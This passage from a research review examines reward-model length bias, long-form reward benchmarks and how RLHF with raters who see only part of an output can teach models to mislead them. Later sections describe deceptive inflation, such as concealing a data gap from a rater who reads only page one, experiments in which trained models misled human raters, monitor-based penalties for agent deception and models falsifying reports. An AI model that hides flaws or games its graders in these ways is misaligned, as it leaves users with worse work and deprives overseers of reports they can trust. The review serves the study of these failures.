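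Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter responses won equally often, had mixed results. On Stack Exchange, it led to shorter responses that won 57% of the time against responses from the standard method. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests it had learned little except length. On RLCD, the correlation with length was still 0.62 after balancing.

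These models are long out of date, and their responses were at most a few paragraphs. Later studies found the same bias in newer models, though also mostly with short responses.

### A preference for length has limits

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Anthropic's crowdworker labels. They tested the models separately on pairs where the crowdworker chose the longer response (58% of the total) and pairs where the crowdworker chose the shorter one.

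| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer response won | Accuracy when the shorter response won |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard training | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected for length | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard training | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected for length | 69.1% | 66.4% |

With standard training, the Gemma model was right slightly less than half the time when the crowdworker had preferred the shorter response. Its overall accuracy was still 66.4%, because crowdworkers preferred the longer response more often.

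The correction uses a second, much smaller model trained to predict a response's reward from its length alone. The researchers then continued training the reward model with an added penalty for any correlation between its scores and these predictions. They kept the Bradley-Terry loss so that the reward model would still fit the labels. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

The smaller model's rewards rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. Subtracting a fixed amount per token, a common correction for this bias, would therefore remove too little from short responses or too much from long ones. The data contained mostly short replies, so the curve can't be extended to a report of several thousand words.

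Human preferences seem to follow a similar pattern. Wen and colleagues found that their annotators favoured the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, but tended to favour the shorter one when it was very large. Responses averaged only about 440 Chinese characters, so a difference that was very large in this project might be quite small for a research report.

GPT-4o appeared to favor longer responses more than the human annotators did. The responses it chose were 16% longer on average than those it rejected, compared with less than 2% for the annotators. Replacing people with a language model could therefore worsen a reward model's length bias, even when the language model is instructed to ignore length, as GPT-4o was here.

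It is also unclear how much of the preference for length a correction should remove. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often like longer responses because they contain more detail, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have done. Removing all correlation with length is justified only if none of that correlation reflects quality.

### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

A correction can also succeed at reducing length and still make the trained model worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this problem "reward bias substitution" in a May 2026 paper of that name. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, using one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models and a penalty for length:

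corrected reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tried values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. With λ = 8, a response loses 8 points for every 100 tokens.

The penalty made responses shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers and got fewer questions right on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions without answer choices. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

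Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as training exploiting the easiest way to raise the score. If a reward model gives extra points for length and a confident tone, neither of which reflects quality, the easiest way is to write more until a length penalty cancels that advantage, and then it is to sound confident.

A simpler explanation may be that caveats take up space, so a model under pressure to be brief will probably drop them whether or not the reward model favours confidence. It may also write out less reasoning before it answers, which could explain the lower accuracy. Either way, a developer who checked only response length would think the correction had worked.

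Testing the reward model on a fixed set of responses may not reveal the problem. A developer can adjust the reward model until its scores no longer depend on length in that set, but the language model then learns to write different responses, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only on the fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the bias or gone too far.

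They also reviewed 30 published works on corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to establish success, though the corrections may still have worked. Zhao and colleagues, for example, trained language models with their corrected reward model. In one comparison, average response length fell from 254 to 174 tokens, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. Results also improved on two other benchmarks. This is much better evidence than reward-model accuracy alone, but it doesn't show whether the model became overconfident.

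Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing corrections on the responses that models produce after training, or on the highest-scoring responses from a large set. Developers should then report changes in confidence and flattery as well as length and correctness. For long reports, it would also make sense to check whether the model has dropped warnings and exceptions, since these are easy to cut.

### A benchmark for responses of several thousand words

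Most tests of reward models use responses of at most a few hundred tokens. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) built *Long-form RewardBench* to test them on longer ones. The chosen responses average 3,208 tokens (roughly 2,400 words), and the longest has over 36,000. They include answers to questions, answers based on retrieved documents (RAG), chat replies, creative and other writing, and solutions to math problems.

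No human raters chose the winners. For everything except mathematics, the labels came from this procedure:

1. GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and gave each criterion a weight.
2. GPT-4o scored the responses on the criteria, and a program added up the weighted scores.
3. The program picked one response at random as the chosen one, along with three that had scored lower.
4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the chosen response with each of the other three. The researchers kept the set only if the chosen response was clearly better every time.

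For mathematics, a program checked whether each solution was correct.

A reward model has to give the chosen response the highest score of the four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time, or 50% on the mathematical problems, which have only two responses each. The researchers tested classifiers, which output a single number for each response, and generative reward models, which are language models that write their verdicts as text. In the main results, the generative models received all the responses to a prompt together and named the best.

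The table shows averages calculated from the published scores of the 22 best-performing models:

| Type of response | 16 classifiers | 6 generative models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 61% | 56% | 25% |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 71% | 67% | 25% |
| Chat | 72% | 72% | 25% |
| Writing | 75% | 72% | 25% |
| Mathematics | 70% | 78% | 50% |
| Overall | 70% | 70% | – |

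Huang and colleagues conclude that classifiers perform better overall, but the two averages are practically the same. Their stronger point is that classifiers do this well despite being much smaller. A 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier ranks first at 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 (74.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (74.4%). Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

The first-place score may contain an error. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 classifiers score about 87% on question answering, where no other model exceeds 61.1%. Their overall scores also don't match the weighted averages of their separate scores, although those of several other leading models do. Without these two, the classifiers' average on question answering falls to 57%.

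Generative models had their clearest advantage over classifiers in mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2%. They can write out the reasoning and check each step before judging a response, while a classifier has to output a score directly.

### Whether long responses are harder to judge

Huang and colleagues also conclude that reward models do significantly worse on long text than on general text. Their scores on long responses are lower than on the original RewardBench, where most of the same models score between 84% and 95%, but that benchmark is easier because each item has only two responses. On RewardBench 2, where models must pick the best of several responses, as they do in the long-response test, the 22 models average 71.8%, very close to their 70.2% on the long responses. Because the tasks differ, the scores alone don't establish whether length makes reward models less accurate.

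The labels make the results harder to interpret, because a high score mostly means agreement with GPT-4o and Gemini, which may have missed errors that a specialist would catch. GPT-4o did worst of the 22 models, with 60.9%, even though most of the labels were based on its own scores. Asking it to pick a winner directly evidently gave different results from asking it to score responses against a list of criteria.

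The chosen responses were also longer than the rejected ones, by 17% overall and 55% for answers from retrieved documents. Huang and colleagues argue, reasonably, that longer responses often contain more useful information. But GPT-4o also favoured longer responses in the *CHEEMS* data, and a reward model with the same bias would score well here. Comparing each model with a rule that always picks the longest response would show how much this bias could affect the scores.

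### Where an error is easiest to miss

A separate experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers knew what was wrong with each response. They had Gemini 2.5 write responses to 100 prompts at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then inserted a false statement or harmful content into one copy of each response, and a correct or harmless equivalent at the same place in another copy. They tested more positions in longer responses, which gave 7,200 pairs in total. A reward model passed if it preferred the clean copy.

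The tests covered two models of different types, GPT-4o and an earlier Skywork classifier. GPT-4o became less accurate as responses got longer, and it missed more errors in the middle of a response than at the beginning or end. Length affected the classifier much less, but it was better at detecting errors near the end.

People tend to read the beginning of a response and skip the end, so this classifier and its human raters could have opposite weaknesses. But the classifier wouldn't necessarily correct the raters' mistakes. If raters regularly approve responses with errors in the final paragraphs, it will learn not to penalise those errors, however well it can detect them. One model of each type is also too few to establish a general difference.

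### Training on short or long responses

The researchers then asked whether a reward model needs to be trained on long examples to judge long responses. They produced 30,000 preference pairs with much the same automatic procedure and divided them into four groups by length. They trained classifiers and generative reward models on each group and tested all the models on the benchmark.

The length of the training examples made little difference to the classifiers. Generative models tended to do better when trained on longer responses, and those based on Qwen did much better than those based on Llama.

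Huang and colleagues conclude that classifiers generalise better to long text than generative models do, but the experiment doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that a classifier reads one response at a time, while a generative model choosing between four pieces of writing from the benchmark reads about 9,000 tokens on average and then has to write a valid answer. Training on short examples may leave the generative model poorly prepared for that.

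The classifiers may instead have learned simple patterns that work at any length, such as a preference for detail or a tidy structure. The training and test labels came from much the same procedure, so such patterns would have helped predict both. Testing the classifiers on the responses with inserted errors would help distinguish the two explanations.

If classifiers generalise this well, developers could save money by training a reward model on careful labels for short responses and using it on long ones. The model can learn from short responses that false claims are bad, but it is less likely to learn that a recommendation on page nine shouldn't contradict the evidence on page two, because short responses rarely contain contradictions so far apart.

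### Text that the reward model never reads

A reward model can also process only part of a response, because models have a maximum input length and developers often cut off whatever doesn't fit. Suppose two reports have the same first 16,000 tokens, but one ends with a dangerous recommendation. A reward model that receives only those tokens will give both reports the same score. The loss on that pair stays at 0.69 however the model changes, so the model learns nothing from the label, even if the rater read every word.

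The effect is worse if the reports also differ earlier on. A careful rater may have rejected one because of its ending, but the model will instead learn to penalize something in the part it receives as input, such as the style of the introduction.

Liu and colleagues set a limit of 16,000 tokens when training Skywork-Reward-V2 because most of their examples fit within it. That limit is ample for chat, but the longest responses in *Long-form RewardBench* are more than twice that length. Developers who train on reports should therefore state the limit, how many examples exceeded it, and which part of those examples they removed.

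### The experiment that is still needed

None of these studies directly tests how the quality of human labels for long responses affects a reward model. Skywork AI varied what annotators could check, but measured the results on general benchmarks. *CHEEMS* compared people with GPT-4o on short responses. *Long-form RewardBench* uses long responses, but its training and test labels came from automatic procedures. None of the three compares crowdworkers with experts.

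A direct test could start with several thousand pairs of long responses, some with serious errors inserted at known places. Three groups would label the same pairs: crowdworkers who see only part of each response, crowdworkers who see all of it, and experts with time to check the facts. Researchers would then train a separate copy of the same reward model on each group's labels and test each copy on new pairs where they know which response is flawed.

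Researchers should also repeat the training with different numbers of labels. If the crowdworkers' mistakes are mostly random, the reward model trained on their labels should gradually catch up with the one trained on the experts' labels as the number grows. If the crowdworkers tend to miss the same things, the gap should remain.

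## Models trained against raters who miss part of the output

A reward model that gives flawed responses slightly higher scores does little harm when it is only used to score existing text. It does more harm when developers train a language model to score well with it, because a flaw that was rare in the preference data can then become common in new responses.

### How a rare error becomes common

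During RLHF, developers usually limit how far the language model can drift from its starting point. Under ideal conditions, with unlimited data and exact optimization, the trained model's probability of writing a response is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β allows more drift. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this formula to study why trained models agree too readily with their users.

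The same formula applies to errors that raters miss. Suppose 2% of a model's responses contain a certain error, and the reward model scores those responses 0.35 higher, as in the earlier example where a majority of raters favoured the polished but flawed response. If the responses otherwise score the same, training has these effects:

| β | Responses with the error after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% |
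| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 96% |

The raters' preference is equally small in every row. If the reward model instead scored the flawed responses 0.35 lower, training with β = 0.1 would cut the error to about 0.06%. The sign of the preference therefore matters most. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the sycophancy result in similar terms, saying that the direction of change depends on whether the behaviour correlates with higher rewards among the responses the starting model already writes.

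Real training uses limited data and never reaches the exact optimum, so these percentages only illustrate the mechanism.

### A rater who has to guess about the rest

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a model when the rater sees only part of what it did. Their account has five steps:

1. The model does something with a true value. For a research report, this could include the whole text and the searches and calculations behind it.
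2. The rater sees an observation, such as the first page.
3. The rater forms a belief about the rest, giving a probability to each version of the full behaviour that could lie behind the observation.
4. The rater averages the true values of those versions, weighted by their probabilities. The result is the apparent value.
5. The rater compares two responses using the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent values in place of true ones.

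A rater can have the right preferences and reason correctly about what they see, yet misjudge an output because they missed part of it. Standard RLHF doesn't account for this, so the reward model learns how good outputs appear to the rater, and training maximizes that apparent quality.

Training a model against raters who miss part of its output can cause two failures. Lang and colleagues define both by comparison with a reference model, which in their main result is the best possible model.

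### Deceptive inflation

A model shows deceptive inflation relative to the reference model if raters overestimate its value more, on average, and its apparent value is also higher.

Suppose a model is writing a ten-page report and the data has a gap that it can't fix. If it admits the gap on page one, the report is worth 6 points, and the rater values it at 6. If it leaves the admission out, the report is worth only 2. The rater reads just the first page and believes that a report with a clean first page has an 80% chance of being sound, and worth 10, and a 20% chance of concealing a gap, and worth 2. Its apparent value is

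0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4

The rater therefore prefers the worse report, and overestimates it by 6.4 points. The definition doesn't require the model to intend anything.

A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive. If the rater believed that fewer than half of reports with clean first pages were sound, the apparent value would fall below 6 and the rater would prefer the candid report. Lang and colleagues found a similar threshold in a simulation of a software agent that could suppress error messages. The agent switched to ordinary logging at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

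The rater's belief can also become outdated. Perhaps 80% of clean first pages belonged to sound reports before training, but that share will fall as the model learns to leave out admissions. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the model behaved would give correct feedback on average, but they call this case unrealistic.

### Overjustification

A model shows overjustification if its true value is lower than the reference model's, but raters underestimate it less than they do the reference model. Such a model gives up some quality to make its work look better.

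Suppose a model can answer a question in one page after checking its sources, without describing the checks. This answer is worth 9 points. The rater can't tell whether the model checked anything, and gives a 40% chance that it did (worth 9) and a 60% chance that it didn't (worth 3). The apparent value is

0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4

The model could instead write eight pages documenting every check. That answer is worth 7 to the user, who has to search for the conclusion, and the rater also values it at 7 because the checks are visible. The rater picks the longer answer, so training leaves the user with an answer worth 2 points less. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

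Overjustification might explain part of the preference for longer responses that other researchers have measured. A rater with no time to check a short answer could reasonably trust a long one more if it shows its working. Those studies did not separate this motive from a preference for length itself.

### What the theorem proves

For any response, the apparent value equals the true value plus any overestimate minus any underestimate. The same holds for averages over everything a model writes:

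apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose RLHF produces the model with the highest apparent value, but a different model has the highest true value. The trained model looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. The first is called deceptive inflation and the second overjustification.

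The proof assumes that there is one rater with fixed values, who chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the best possible model. It also assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same observation. This is true of a text window that always displays the first page, but not of raters who each skip different paragraphs, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

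The theorem also doesn't imply that RLHF makes a model worse than it was before training. A model could improve a great deal and still fall short of the best possible model through deceptive inflation or overjustification. How far it falls short depends on the task and the rater's beliefs.

### When labels still reveal the true preferences

A developer who knows what raters saw, and what they assumed about the rest, can sometimes infer their true preferences from the labels. Lang and colleagues prove that this is possible if different sets of true values always lead to different choices, except for sets that differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect which response is best.

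In the report example, suppose the developer knows that the rater thinks the report is 80% likely to be sound and 20% likely to have a concealed gap, and has inferred the apparent value of 8.4. True values of 10 for a sound report and 2 for one with a concealed gap would explain it, but so would 8 and 10 respectively, since 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 is also 8.4. A reward model that learned the second pair would score reports with concealed gaps above sound ones. If raters also read some sound reports in full and valued them at 10, only the first pair would fit. Having raters read even a few responses in full could therefore help the developer interpret the other labels.

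In four simulated settings, Lang and colleagues trained models against raters who missed part of the output. Standard RLHF never learned the best behaviour, while a version given the rater's beliefs learned it in three settings. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the labels in that setting were consistent with more than one set of values.

They also prove that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values, provided the labels would determine those values if the beliefs were specified correctly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the theory to cases where developers can't specify the beliefs exactly and have to use a broader model that covers them. In practice, the beliefs are hard to determine. Tracking a rater's cursor can reveal which paragraphs they skipped, but not what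 they assumed those paragraphs contained.

### An experiment with three minutes per question

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024; not the *CHEEMS* team) measured whether training made models more accurate or only more convincing. Lang and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of behaviour consistent with deceptive inflation.

In the main task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answers. The researchers started with a version of Llama-2-7B that they had trained on human answers and arguments.

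The raters were 35 freelancers from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The researchers had hired 45 and dropped those who did badly in a trial, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. Raters saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

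At 250 words a minute, a rater would get through a fifth of the roughly 3,750-word passage in three minutes. So most raters must have judged the short response after seeing only part of the source, even though they had access to all of it.

The researchers trained the model with two reward models. One was fitted to people's judgments of answers to these questions, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They also ran a programming task, in which ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. In both tasks, raters judged outputs on 250 problems without knowing whether each output came from before or after training.

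| Before → after training | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Incorrect outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any column. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so raters judged incorrect outputs for the same problems each time. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time.

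Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because raters used the full three minutes for both sets of answers, and those in the programming task spent slightly longer on programs written after training. In each setting, 71% to 90% of raters made more mistakes on outputs written after training, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain of the three because it had only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049.

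Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the problems. Accuracy rose, and raters' acceptance of incorrect outputs increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than RLHF in general, caused the effect.

### Who could read the passage

Whether the experiment represents ordinary RLHF is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the raters were the only participants with the whole passage:

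| Participant in the question task | What they or it received |
|---|---|
| People whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model | Arguments and tool-checked quotations, without the whole passage |
| Both reward models, while scoring answers | Question, options and argument, without the passage |
| Language model during training | A passage cut to roughly 480 tokens |
| Raters in the final test | The whole passage, for three minutes |

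GPT-4o judged that about 87% of the shortened passages had too little information to answer the question. A reward model without the passage also can't score an argument on whether it is true, only on whether it resembles arguments people liked. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model in this position has little to learn except how to sound right. When they repeated the original training, their models picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

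They then reran the version with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To isolate the effect of withholding the passage, the researchers removed it again but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so having the passage accounts for most of the improvement. However, reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while the reward rises, no longer occurred. This undercuts their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The older model or the original prompts must have contributed.

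Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human test, so they can't show whether raters would accept fewer incorrect answers from the corrected model. A model could become more convincing even if its accuracy didn't change. They also didn't rerun the programming task. The training setup for that task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result.

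The original researchers replied that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They added that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and stood by their claim that the deception was unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions these choices. This objection is slightly too strong, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model received a shortened version. A reader could easily assume that the researchers left the passage out of the table for brevity.

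The control experiment gives the original team some support. If it used the same shortened passages, it shows that the model could still learn to be more accurate when the reward depended on accuracy. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a reward model without access to the source can train a language model to be more convincing without making it more accurate. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a developer whose reward model receives the source but whose raters skim it, because nobody tested that combination.

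### Later tests with newer models

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Someone who sees only an agent's final answer can't tell whether it ran the searches it reports.

They trained a second model, the monitor, to read the full record of what the agent did and point out deception. A third model checked the monitor's claims, and the agent lost reward for those it confirmed. In the report example, omitting the gap gains 2.4 points with the rater (8.4 instead of 6). To deter the omission, the penalty would have to exceed 2.4 points if the monitor always caught it, and 12 points if the monitor caught it one time in five.

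Li and colleagues tested this on versions of Qwen3 and Gemma3 with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They report a 26.0% improvement over the best alternative at reducing deception in a role-playing task, and improvements in honest task success of 15.3% on web-search questions and 39.8% on simulated shopping. The gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent. These results fit the theory's prediction that agents gain less from deception when the evaluator can see more, but the evaluators were models, so the results don't show how human raters would do.

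*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines what a model has learned about its grader. The researchers gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, then put them in a situation where they could avoid trouble only by falsifying a report. The belief had little effect on how often a copy from early in reinforcement learning falsified the report, but a large effect on a copy from late in training. The experiment tested the effect of beliefs about grading, so it doesn't show that training on labels from raters who missed text causes dishonesty.

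Showing raters the whole output may not be enough to prevent this problem. *RLHS* (2025) argues that it arises whenever raters are uncertain, including about what will happen later. For example, a rater can read every word of financial advice and still have to guess whether it will work out.

### From the experiments to crowd labels in production

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, which differs from labels by paid annotators. Users, like annotators, often have only a partial view. Lang and colleagues point out that people rated ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it had used, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to train on such ratings.

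The evidence on crowdworkers' labels comes from separate studies. Raters in the PreferRead dataset skipped more towards the end of responses. Studies of length show that reward models can learn habits that raters share, and the theory shows how training would exploit such habits. None of these studies follows one set of crowd labels on long responses from the raters' reading to the finished model's errors, so the size of the effect in production is unknown.

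The effect on the model could be small if crowdworkers mostly skip different passages. Developers can also reduce it by collecting new labels as the model changes and adding rewards from programs that check code or mathematics.

The effect would also be easy to overlook. If a developer trains a model on labels from hurried raters and then has similar raters evaluate it, the errors they miss won't lower its score. In the 2024 experiment, approval rose by 6 to 14 points while accuracy barely changed, and a developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that training had worked. To detect the difference between approval and accuracy, developers need at least some raters with enough time and knowledge to check complete responses.
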